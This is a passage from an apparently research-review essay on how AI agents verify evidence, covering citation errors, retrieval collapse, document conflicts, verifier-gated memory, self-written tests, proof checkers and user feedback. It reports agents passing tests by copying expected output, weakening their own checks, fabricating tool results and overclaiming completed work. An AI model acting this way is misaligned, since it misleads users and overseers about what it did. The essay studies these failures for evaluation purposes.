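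The problem is easy to reduce with a small tool that tests an address and looks it up in the archive. When Rao and colleagues gave three models this tool, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access. In an earlier trial, a much smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

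A working link is the least that a reader needs, though. The tool would pass the textbook page on Taylor series.

### Which agent introduces the error?

In most deep research systems, several agents handle the evidence before it reaches the report. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final text. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in three open-source systems of this kind. A judge model started from a sentence in the report that its citations did not support. It checked whether the agent that wrote the sentence had support for it in its input, and whether that agent had carried the citations over. If the agent had done both, the judge moved back to the agent that had supplied the input.

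| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by searchers, working from one page | 3.8% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Mistakes by researchers | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Mistakes by the orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Share of errors in the report that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

The first three rows give the share of sampled sentences or extracts that contained a mistake. Agents that worked from a single page were reliable. When AI-Q's searcher summarized all the pages from a query together, its error rate rose from 3.8% to 62%. The problem is combining sources, which fits the decline that Onweller and colleagues saw as the number of searches grew.

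In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the errors that reached the report were missing or incomplete citations, while fabrications made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q and 11% in MS-Agent. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, fabrications made up 95%, and were typically precise statistics attributed to sources that did not contain them.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately. When they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes, the share of claims that the citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. When they instead added one sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, the share rose to 69.6%. The standard errors are three to four points, so either gain could be due to chance. The first change is still sensible, for the same reason that a reviewer should get the raw error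 message rather than the planner's account of it.

The tracing covered only 20 research questions, and the judge model agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. The tracing also did not evaluate the web pages themselves.

### Retrieving one's own answers

Now suppose that the agents save their report on the backups to the company's internal wiki. A month later, somebody asks the same question and a new team of agents searches the files. It finds the manual and, ranked above it, the saved report, which answers the question directly. The two agree, but the report was based on the manual, so retrieving it feeds the agents' earlier conclusion back to them without adding independent evidence.

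*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated this on the scale of the web, starting with real pages that commercial AI systems had cited for a question. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the available pages, then turned one or more of its answers into online articles. These articles replaced all the original pages at once in one design, and one page per round in another. In the third and most realistic design, they joined a growing pool from which a search program chose what the model read next.

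Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. For list questions, this meant all ten answers named exactly the same items. Depending on the experiment, between 2% and 32% of the questions already met this standard before the model had read any of its own articles. When the model read none of its own articles, the answers did not converge.

One of Druck and Smith's questions was who the best current Twitch streamers were. At first, xQc appeared in half of the answers. After five rounds he was in all of them, and Ninja, whom many of the early answers had mentioned, had disappeared. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, different names survived each time, so the process was preserving chance results of sampling rather than moving toward a better answer.

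A single article was often enough to start this convergence. In the design that replaced one page per round, 3% of list questions had converged at the start and 23% after the first replacement. In that round, the model cited 38.9% of its own articles, compared with 9.4% of the other AI-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Part of the gap arose because its own articles answered the question more directly. Among pages with top marks for relevance, directness and organization, the model cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the other pages. Druck and Smith suspect that models prefer their own writing, but can't tell whether the cause is the style or the content.

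Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing firm, and many of their questions compare products and brands, which marketers want AI systems to mention. Most of the questions have no single right answer. The researchers deliberately left out factual questions because they reasoned that answers to those should converge. When answers about the best streamers or video games converge, they lose variety, not accuracy. This loss resembles the model collapse that can follow when developers train models on model-written text. The simulations add no new human writing after the start, and they do not establish that similar convergence is happening on the real web.

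*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), by researchers at the South Korean search company NAVER, used 1,000 questions with known answers and ten web pages for each. The researchers then added as many as 20 articles per question, which a small model had written by combining those pages, with instructions to make them attractive to search engines. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Yet the accuracy of the final answers changed little, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model did the ranking.

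Answers stayed accurate because the new articles restated the old pages. The correct answer appeared in 67% of the new articles, compared with 52% of the originals. Rewriting can make information easier to find, but it adds no evidence, so 30 pages that agree would represent at most ten sources. If an original page later turned out to be wrong, the copies would still repeat the error.

Yu and colleagues also tried articles with deliberately altered facts. With BM25, these took 19% to 24% of the top ten places in the later rounds, but the language model ranked almost all of them below the top ten. Accuracy with BM25 fell by less than three points, because the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited the false articles. A ranking model can apparently recognize many bad pages from their text, but competent copies contain nothing that would let it do so.

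### When a document contradicts the model

A retrieved document may contradict what the model learned in training. Early experiments on such conflicts gave very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which they followed the document 96% of the time. Models followed the document more often when it was better written. Longpre's group had only swapped names in existing passages, while Xie's had used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

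Whether they should give way depends on who is more likely to be right. For a yes-or-no question, let q be the probability that the model's own belief is correct and r the probability that the document is. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the document is right with probability

r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + q(1 − r)].

With q = 0.9, that is 31% when r = 0.8 and 68% when r = 0.95. The model should prefer the document's answer exactly when r is greater than q, and a document's fluency is weak evidence about r. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes a system along these lines, which keeps both answers and makes trust in the document an explicit setting. Ordinary retrieval has no such step. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes "resolution", where a system detects the conflict and settles it, from "compliance", where it simply adopts the document's answer.

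Models still often follow documents that are wrong. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models questions in psychology, economics and health that the models could reliably answer, and gave them an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong option. The models mostly adopted the wrong answer. Across this and two older tests, only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model followed the document without comment. In flagged adoption, the model pointed out the problem but still followed the document. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the explanation to the user.

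Agents that can search further do not necessarily do better. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents two passages with contradictory answers. Accuracy fell by more than 30 points in all four setups with results, and from 58% to 3% in one that used GPT-5. Scoring was strict, so a reply that fairly set out both sides may have counted as wrong. On longer tasks that needed many searches, the agents tended to come across the relevant answers early. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the correct one appeared most often in the first tenth of the run.

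Agents disclosed unresolved conflicts much more often when a short instruction told them to. On one set of questions, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 61%, while its accuracy fell from 30% to 23%. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the drop in accuracy was statistically significant.

In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the document was always wrong, so following it always counted as a failure. In practice, the document is often right and the model out of date, which is the main reason for fetching documents. Habitually resisting them would therefore also cause errors. Telling the user that the document and the model disagree is useful whichever one is right.

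None of this would help with the manual. The model learned nothing about this company's backups in training, so nothing it learned could contradict the manual.

### What provenance, dates and independent sources can repair

Provenance is the record of where a statement came from. A harness can store the URL, fetch time and exact extract beside each passage. It can also prevent the agent from citing pages it never opened, a restriction that Rao and colleagues recommend. These measures would prevent most invented links and make the remaining errors easy to check.

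It is harder to establish where the page's author got the information. Druck and Smith suggest filtering out AI-written pages, but they note that detection software is easy to fool and that a chatbot's list written up by hand would pass any such filter. The filter would also remove AI-written pages that report real measurements. Yu and colleagues want search engines to weigh provenance along with relevance and to screen documents before indexing them, though they have not tested either idea. Tracing information to its source is much easier inside a company, where the harness can label every document that an agent wrote and link it to its evidence, so the team that finds the wiki report can follow the link to the manual.

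An agent can use a document's date to see that it is too old to answer the question. A manual last revised in January cannot be evidence about a key that somebody changed in the spring, though the agent could not learn of the change from the date alone.

Several sources help if they are independent, but ten news stories based on one press release are not independent. Asking a search engine for more varied results may turn up a dissenting page, but Druck and Smith point out that when every page agrees, it can be hard to tell real consensus from a lack of variety. An agent has to trace the pages back to the original measurements and count the people or instruments that made them.

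The help-desk ticket would pass all these tests. Its named author tried to open a file, it was written after the change, and it doesn't rely on the manual. But it exists only because an employee happened to need an old spreadsheet. If nobody had tried to recover a file since the spring, no document would show whether files could be recovered, and the agent could at best retrieve the instructions for running a restore.

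## Running code, tests, simulators and proof checkers

If no document shows whether a company can recover its backed-up files, an agent can find out by trying to restore one. The agent writes the command, but the stored data, the encryption key and the backup software determine the result. A language model can often predict what a command will print, but until someone runs it, the model would make the same prediction whether or not the key had changed.

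Some programs only compute what follows from information already in the agent's context. A script that multiplies 17 by 23, for example, adds nothing new about the world, but it is more reliable than the model's own arithmetic. A restore command, by contrast, also reads the stored file and the current key, so its output can contain information that was not in the context.

A software test runs the code and compares the observed result with an expected value that the test's author wrote down. The expected value is a claim about how the code should behave, and rerunning the test doesn't check whether that claim is correct.

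### A gate that runs a check

Chen and colleagues proved that no gate can reliably tell good lessons from bad by reading text alone. They also designed a gate that runs a check first, and called the method Stochastic Reflective Memory Ascent. A worker agent has a task τ and a memory m, a list of lessons in plain text. The table shows one round at Company W, where only the weekly copies are readable.

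| Step | In symbols | At Company W |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task with the current memory | x = g(τ, m) | Restore 20 sample files by following the current notes |
| Check the result and score it from 0 (no fault) to 1 | s = verifier(x, τ), R = ρ(s) | 6 of the 20 fail, so R = 0.3 |
| Have the model write one new lesson | c ~ p(· given x, s, τ, m) | "Use the weekly copies" |
| Add the lesson to a copy of the memory | m′ = m ⊕ c | The notes with the new line |
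| Do the task again in the same way | x′ = g(τ, m′) | Restore the same 20 files |
| Check and score the new result | R′ = ρ(verifier(x′, τ)) | 3 of the 20 fail, so R′ = 0.15 |
| Keep the new memory only if its score is lower | m ← m′ if R′ < R, otherwise m | 0.15 is below 0.3, so the line stays |

The language model can still write bad lessons, but the gate determines which ones stay. "Use the nightly copies" would have raised the score to 0.65, and the gate would have discarded it. The gate also discards lessons that make no difference. The procedure g has to be the same both times, or a lesson could pass because the second sample of files was easier.

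The score can never rise from one round to the next. How fast it falls depends on how often the model finds an improvement. Chen and colleagues assume that each round produces an accepted lesson with probability at least c₁R^β, where β is between 0 and 1, and that an accepted lesson removes at least a fraction c₂ of the score on average. Let c = c₁c₂, and let r(T) be the expected score after T rounds. If β is 0,

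r(T) ≤ (1 − c)ᵀ r(0).

If β is greater than 0, improvements get harder to find as fewer faults remain, and the bound is

r(T) ≤ [r(0)^(−β) + cβT]^(−1/β).

With a starting value of 0.3 and c = 0.1, after 100 rounds the first bound is below 0.00001, while the second, with β = 1, is still 0.075.

### What a perfect score has to mean

The company cares less about the score R than about the true shortfall V, such as the share of all its files that staff could not restore. Chen and colleagues connect the two with a calibration condition. There must be some finite number L such that, for every memory the agents could reach,

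V(m) ≤ L · R(m).

If L is 2, a score of 0.05 guarantees the true shortfall is at most 0.1. A score of 0 guarantees there is no shortfall, whatever L is.

That guarantee at zero is the hard part to meet. When R is the share of 20 tests that fail, any nonzero score is at least 1/20. V is never more than 1, so L = 20 satisfies the condition at every nonzero score. Whether the condition holds then depends only on whether passing all 20 tests ensures a perfect result.

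Suppose the 20 sample files are all documents, but a tenth of the company's files are databases, and none of the databases can be recovered. Once every sample file restores correctly, R is 0 and V is 0.1, so no L satisfies 0.1 ≤ L × 0. Before then, the gate may have accepted lessons that helped with documents but harmed databases. Afterward, it will reject every new lesson, including one that would repair the databases, because no score can be lower than 0.

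Chen and colleagues think the condition suits complete proof checkers and games in which a program can compute the exact value of every position. They note that for an incomplete test suite, their theorem applies only to the score. The condition also allows checks that are too strict. If somebody has damaged one of the originals since the backup, a correct copy will never match it, and R can never fall below 0.05. This breaks the assumption that there is always an improvement to find, although the inequality still holds.

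### The gate in two games

The main experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. The verifier searched all possible sequences of moves to find the fewest steps to the next delivery. The table compares results under the different rules for accepting lessons, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Harmful lessons accepted | Helpful lessons accepted | Final risk |
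|---|---|---|---|
| Write no lessons | – | – | 0.65 |
| Accept every lesson | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Let a model judge the text | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
| Let the verifier decide | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

The text-only gate did much better than accepting all advice. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, since a model that knows something about kitchens can often guess which advice will help. The team made 16, 14 and 13 deliveries in the three kitchens with the verifier, and 14, 11 and 10 with the text-only gate.

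The verifier let through 6.2% of harmful lessons, even though its calculation was exact and the game was small, with known rules. The calculation went only as far as the next delivery, whereas Chen and colleagues judged harm by a separate measure of the whole task. A plan that sped up the next dish but delayed later ones would therefore get a good score from the verifier.

They also tested whether the gate's behaviour in some runs predicts how the risk falls in others. They estimated β at 0.52 from three of the five runs, and the resulting curve closely followed the other two, with a correlation of 0.94. Improvements became rarer as the risk fell.

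In another game, an orchestrator assigned work to three workers whose capacities it could not see. The capacities were 3, 5 and 8 until the tenth round, when they changed to 9, 5 and 4. The text-only gate had not detected the change after 20 rounds, which was almost inevitable because the change did not alter any text already written.

The comparison between two versions of the grounded gate is more informative. One rescored the current memory every round, as the algorithm requires, and the other kept the old score. The first switched to the new best worker after 2.5 rounds on average, and the second after 7.8. An old score can block a correction. If the current plan scored 0.05 before the change and would score 0.6 now, where lower is better, a new plan that scores 0.3 is an improvement, but a gate that still uses 0.05 will reject it.

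### Noisy checks

Many checks give different results on different runs. A gate that judged changes by one noisy measurement accepted 28.4% of the harmful ones. Repeating the measurement five times cut this to 6.8% and raised the game score from 245 to 312. Varying the number of repeats did almost as well (7.1%) with 82 verifier calls instead of 225.

Chen and colleagues also give a rule with a guarantee. Measure each memory K times, take the averages, and accept the new memory only if its average is lower by more than 2a, where

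a = √[ln(4/δ) / (2K)].

The chance of accepting a harmful change in that round is then at most δ. But with δ = 0.05 and K = 5, the required improvement is 1.32 on a scale that only goes up to 1, so the gate would accept nothing. To accept an improvement of 0.1, it would need 877 measurements of each memory. Five repeats can work well in practice, but they are far too few for the guarantee. Repeating measurements also doesn't add new kinds of data to the sample, such as a database when the sample contains only documents.

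### Testing with the tests that count

Chen and colleagues also ran their system on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects.

| System | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers, lessons gated | Kimi K2.5 | 72.2% |
| Two workers, every lesson accepted | Kimi K2.5 | 58.4% |
| One worker, from the public leaderboard | Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% |
| Two workers, lessons gated | DeepSeek | 71.4% |
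| One worker | DeepSeek | 68.2% |

The 13.8-point difference between the gated and ungated teams is weaker evidence for grounding than it looks, because the gate's verifier was the repository test harness, which was also used to score the tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official harness runs tests specific to the reported issue as well as tests that check whether the patch has broken anything else. A developer who receives a new bug report does not have the issue-specific tests.

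The gated team could therefore check its work against the marking scheme, which by itself could produce a gain of this size. If an agent solved 58.4% of tasks and had two independent attempts at each, with the final tests choosing between them, it would solve

1 − 0.416² ≈ 82.7%.

Attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so the real gain would be smaller. The experiment shows that feedback from the final tests is valuable, but not how much a gate would help if it used the tests that exist before anyone fixes the bug.

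Even with this advantage, the gated team solved only seven more tasks than the single Kimi worker on the leaderboard and 16 more than the single DeepSeek worker. Chance could explain differences of this size. The budgets also may not have been equal, because the text describes the gated and ungated Kimi runs as matched, but the results table does not mark the gated run as controlled.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

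Outside benchmarks, an agent often has to write its own tests, so a model also supplies the expected values. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written, keeping mainly those with faults that few of the benchmarks' own tests exposed. They then had the same models write tests. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

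Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone caught 25%. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained the difference. Tests based on the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less, but were more likely to fail when they did trigger it. A model that has seen the program tends to use the program's output as the expected value in its tests.

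Showing the model somebody else's code has a similar effect. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents a written requirement and a program, and asked for checks that would accept every program meeting the requirement and reject one that did not. The agents succeeded on 45% to 63% of 291 tasks. On a subset of 100 tasks, replacing the correct program with one that violated the requirement lowered the success rates by 19 to 31 percentage points.

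When their checks rejected the program, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually concluded that the checks were wrong and changed them, so they missed many more violations. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually concluded that the program was wrong and still caught most violations, but their checks also rejected the correct program much more often than before.

When a coding agent's own tests pass, that can be almost no evidence that its code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026), ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extended software features over several stages. Hidden tests graded every stage, and the agents never saw the results. When an agent's own last test run passed, the hidden tests for the new behaviour also passed 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages. These figures imply that about 77% of the correct stages and about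 70% of the faulty ones ended with the agent's own tests passing.

Wang and colleagues examined 60 conflicts in which the agent's tests had targeted every requirement and passed. The hidden tests added no requirements in these cases. The specifications stated or implied what the hidden test checked in 46 cases, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

Poor tests may still help an agent that uses them to see what a program does. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests* found that the test files agents wrote contained more lines that print values than lines that check them. A printed value doesn't depend on what the model expected. But when the researchers told four models to write more or fewer test files, the number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500. The agents could run existing tests and other commands throughout, so this result is little evidence about the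 value of running code.

*REAgent* (2026) reports that only 13% of tests from a simple generation method were correct, meaning that they reproduced the bug and passed once a human developer's fix was applied. A more elaborate method raised this to between 23% and 46%, and the paper reports that even these imperfect tests improved the repairs.

### Tests that accept or reject too much

Tests written by human developers also miss faults. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests, and according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but overlooked others.

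Some of the rejections may be mistakes. The first version of the stronger tests required details of the original developer's fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests. The original benchmark has the same problem. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged tests that require more than the task description specifies in 13% of the tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, and in 58% of those they expected to take over an hour. Among these longer tasks, the leading agents solved on average 16% of the flagged ones and 68% of the others. Some apparent failures on hard tasks may therefore be correct solutions that differ from the original fix.

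### Passing without solving the task

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to check. It might delete an assertion, mark the test to be skipped, or write a program that returns the expected answer without calculating it. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a hidden test that printed the exact expected text whenever it failed. An agent that could run this test could pass it by copying that text.

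Honest agents can score worse under such tests. In the same project, a run in which the agent followed the rules had a lower pass rate than one in which the agent broke them.

How often agents tamper with tests depends on the setting. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 steps, as the assignment required. No agent added a marker to skip a test, and no agent's version passed its own tests while failing the original ones. But in 13 confirmed cases, the agent claimed to have completed more than it had. These were ordinary assignments, so they provide little evidence about what agents do when passing is difficult and cheating is easy.

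The usual precaution is to keep some tests hidden and use them only once. If the same hidden tests are used in every round to decide which changes to accept, the agents gradually learn what is in them, because they can infer something about what the tests check from each accepted change.

### Invented and ignored results

The line "restore test passed" in the first section could come from a restore program or from a model that never ran one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model.

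The harness caused much of the problem. It allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in one response, so the model had to make up the call's result to finish the answer. The harness then ended the session without running the call. Ending the response as soon as the model writes a tool call would prevent this. The models tested were also fairly old, and the highest rates may not apply to current ones.

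A real tool call can mislead the agent if its arguments are wrong. After the model wrote the first call of a session, Gurram changed one detail in it, such as the city in a weather request. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The agents could have noticed that the result was for another city, but often they did not. A panel of language models judging the same answers found an increase of only 2.5 percentage points, because it compared them with a short task description that did not include the right temperature.

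*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent in a factory system that was asked about faults at the bonding station and searched for "BOND-1", a name it had invented. The database returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station had an excellent record. The query ran without error, and the empty result was correct because no station had that name. The model invented 43% of the identifiers across 72 tool calls that let it enter any text. Making it choose from a list of valid names would prevent this kind of mistake.

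Tools also fail. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 requests for which the tool never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of cases, the model invented a value, passed on a meaningless one or gave a false reason for not answering. It never did any of these when the tool reported an error, but it did in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success with the value blacked out.

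Telling the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before it answers cut the overall rate to 0.87%. The instruction is easy to add, but the tool had failed in every item of the benchmark, so the result does not show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data. Sethi and colleagues suggest having the software around the tool turn hidden failures into explicit errors, which avoids this risk.

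Agents may also see a bad result and explain it away. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was old or unrelated to its work. It could have checked by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but it did so in only 23 of the 321.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator lets an agent practise without the risk of deleting real files, and the simulator's designer can work out the right answer to every task. Gurram's simulated tools reproduced all 10,396 logged results that the study replayed, which no live weather service could do. But the agent learns from a copy of the world, so its results are evidence about the real system only where the simulator matches it.

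Suppose the company tests restores on a separate practice server that still has the old encryption key and backups from January. Every restore succeeds. The agent has run a real program and read its output correctly, but the output would be the same whatever had happened to the key on the main system.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists ways in which real tools behave worse than simulated ones. A tool may return an old copy of the data, or report success without having changed anything. In one bug report it cites, an agent clicked the same button at least four times in a row. Developers can add known faults like these to a simulator, but not faults nobody has thought of, so at some point the agent has to try the real system, preferably with an action it can undo.

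### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Its verdict depends only on the text it receives, not on observations of the world. Unlike a model reviewing its own argument, though, the checker rejects an invalid step however convincing it sounds.

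The Riemann hypothesis shows how far such checking can go. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed the result, along with a later version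 of 76,000 lines.

Settling the question required no measurement, because the axioms already determined the answer and the difficulty was in deriving it. The loop drew on a great deal of mathematics that the model had learned in training, and Alpöge says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that he guided the approach. But once the proof was written, accepting it as correct no longer required trusting either of them. Calibration also holds here in its strongest form, since a complete proof that passes a sound checker fully establishes the formal statement.

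What the checker leaves to people is whether the formal statement says what they meant. An early version in Lean, by Gomes and Kontorovich, does not mention Riemann's zeta function at all. It uses a related function, eta, and states that if the real part of s is between 0 and 1 and eta(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2. The two functions satisfy

η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s),

and the factor in brackets is never zero in that strip, so eta and zeta have the same zeros there. A mathematician can confirm in a few lines that this is Riemann's hypothesis in another form. But if the strip were missing from the statement, it would be false, because eta has other zeros elsewhere. And if somebody had mistakenly defined eta as a function that is never zero, the statement would be trivially true. The checker would accept a one-line proof of it.

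People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the 17 million lines. They can also test the definitions by using them to prove known theorems. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) formally stated the Riemann hypothesis as part of a larger project that also proved Dirichlet's classical theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. That proof would have been hard to complete with faulty definitions.

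A Lean file can contain extra axioms or placeholders for missing steps, and somebody could tamper with the computer that runs the checker. The Lean project's website lists Comparator, a tool launched in June 2026 that exports a proof and checks it again in an isolated environment.

Outside pure mathematics, the formal statement is usually the part of a proof most likely to be wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses Lean to find coding tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. One model turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and Lean then proves that any program that meets the specification must fail at least one test. The proof is certain, but it applies only to the specification, so if the first model misread the description, the tests may not contradict the description at all.

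### Where the curve seeds came from

A calculation can sometimes also settle a historical question. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help secure much of the web through ECDSA digital signatures. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that each curve came from running a starting number, or seed, through a public scrambling function called SHA-1. Anybody could confirm that a seed led to its curve, but the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without saying how it chose them. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found curves with a secret weakness.

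The testimony about the origin of NIST's elliptic curve seeds was second-hand. In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Schneier reports a rumour that the seeds were scrambled English sentences, and the man who had picked them died in 2023. Searchers tried to guess the sentences. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that one of its models had found in under half an hour that the seeds came instead from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reports reproducing the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

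Reproducing the numbers is far stronger evidence of their origin than anyone's recollection. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even if somebody tried 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) wrong starting points, the chance of hitting a given seed by accident would be one in 2¹⁰⁰. The match shows how the numbers arose, which makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, though the motives of the people involved can only be inferred.

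Unlike the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, the origin of the seeds could have been different, and the published numbers would then almost certainly have been different too. The numbers had therefore contained evidence of the seeds' origin since 2000, and finding it took computation but no new observation.

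## Corrections from users and results of experiments

A test suite or proof checker can give feedback in seconds, but only if someone has already turned the question into a program. No program can determine what a user had in mind or whether a plan will have worked months from now. To find out, an agent depends on slower sources of feedback, such as users' replies and the results of actions and experiments.

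### What a user can add

Users know what they wanted, and often know facts about their situation that they left out of the request. They may also know what happened when they tried the answer. The employee's complaint that a recovered spreadsheet would not open was evidence about the encryption key, because whether the file opened depended on the key. A manager who reads the agents' report and thanks them gives no such evidence, because the manager would have thanked them even if every backup were unreadable.

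Most users say nothing, and their silence is good evidence that something works only when enough of them have probably tried it. Suppose a company's backups have even odds of working, and each employee has a 5% chance of needing to recover a file this month and will complain if the recovery fails. One employee's silence raises the probability that the backups work only from 50% to 51%. If 100 employees act independently and none complains, the probability rises above 99%, because if the backups were broken, the chance of no complaints would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

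### Fixing planted errors

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests how much a correction helps a model that could have looked for the error itself. The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly on software, mathematics and logic, and had a model make four faulty versions of each, planting an error in a different way each time. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database lost its condition, so it would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without a comment explaining the fix. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 comments from real conversations.

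| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also planted the errors, and the smaller one was Qwen3-8B. Elsewhere in the paper, the smaller model's figures for planted errors are 49.2% and 80.8%, so its gain was either 32 or 35 points.

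The model that inserted each error also wrote the comment, so the simulated user knew exactly what was wrong. Vaguer comments helped less. When the comment named the problem but not the solution, the larger model fixed 92.8% of the errors and the smaller one 66%. When it said only that the answer was wrong, they fixed 89.7% and 60%. Even that objection was useful, but it was always true in this test, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would replace a correct answer with a wrong one because a user wrongly objected to it.

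Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter the comments from real conversations, removing about half of them because they reflected one person's preferences. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions that it should be vegan. Removing such comments makes sense if the aim is to improve a model for everybody, but an agent helping this user needs that information and would not have found it in any document or test.

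The scores for the real conversations are also less reliable. A judge model decided whether each revision had dealt with the user's comment. Its decisions agreed well with human annotation on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on real conversations (0.24). And it would have counted a revision as a success even if the comment it followed was mistaken.

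### Corrections that a judge model misses

Developers often check whether a change has helped by having a judge model compare two answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a judge model compare two revisions of each answer, one made with the user's feedback and one made without it, but did not show the judge the user's comment. For the larger model's planted errors, the judge chose the revision made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that user feedback makes answers worse.

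When only the revision with feedback fixed a planted error, the judge preferred the fixed answer 81% of the time for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. In the same comparison on real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%.

When the judge compared the original answer with a version that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. The revisions differed in many other ways, and a larger share of the changes in those made without feedback were stylistic, which the researchers think swayed the judge. Shared errors also contributed to the judge's mistakes. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time on errors it had been able to fix by itself and 72% of the time on errors it had fixed only with feedback.

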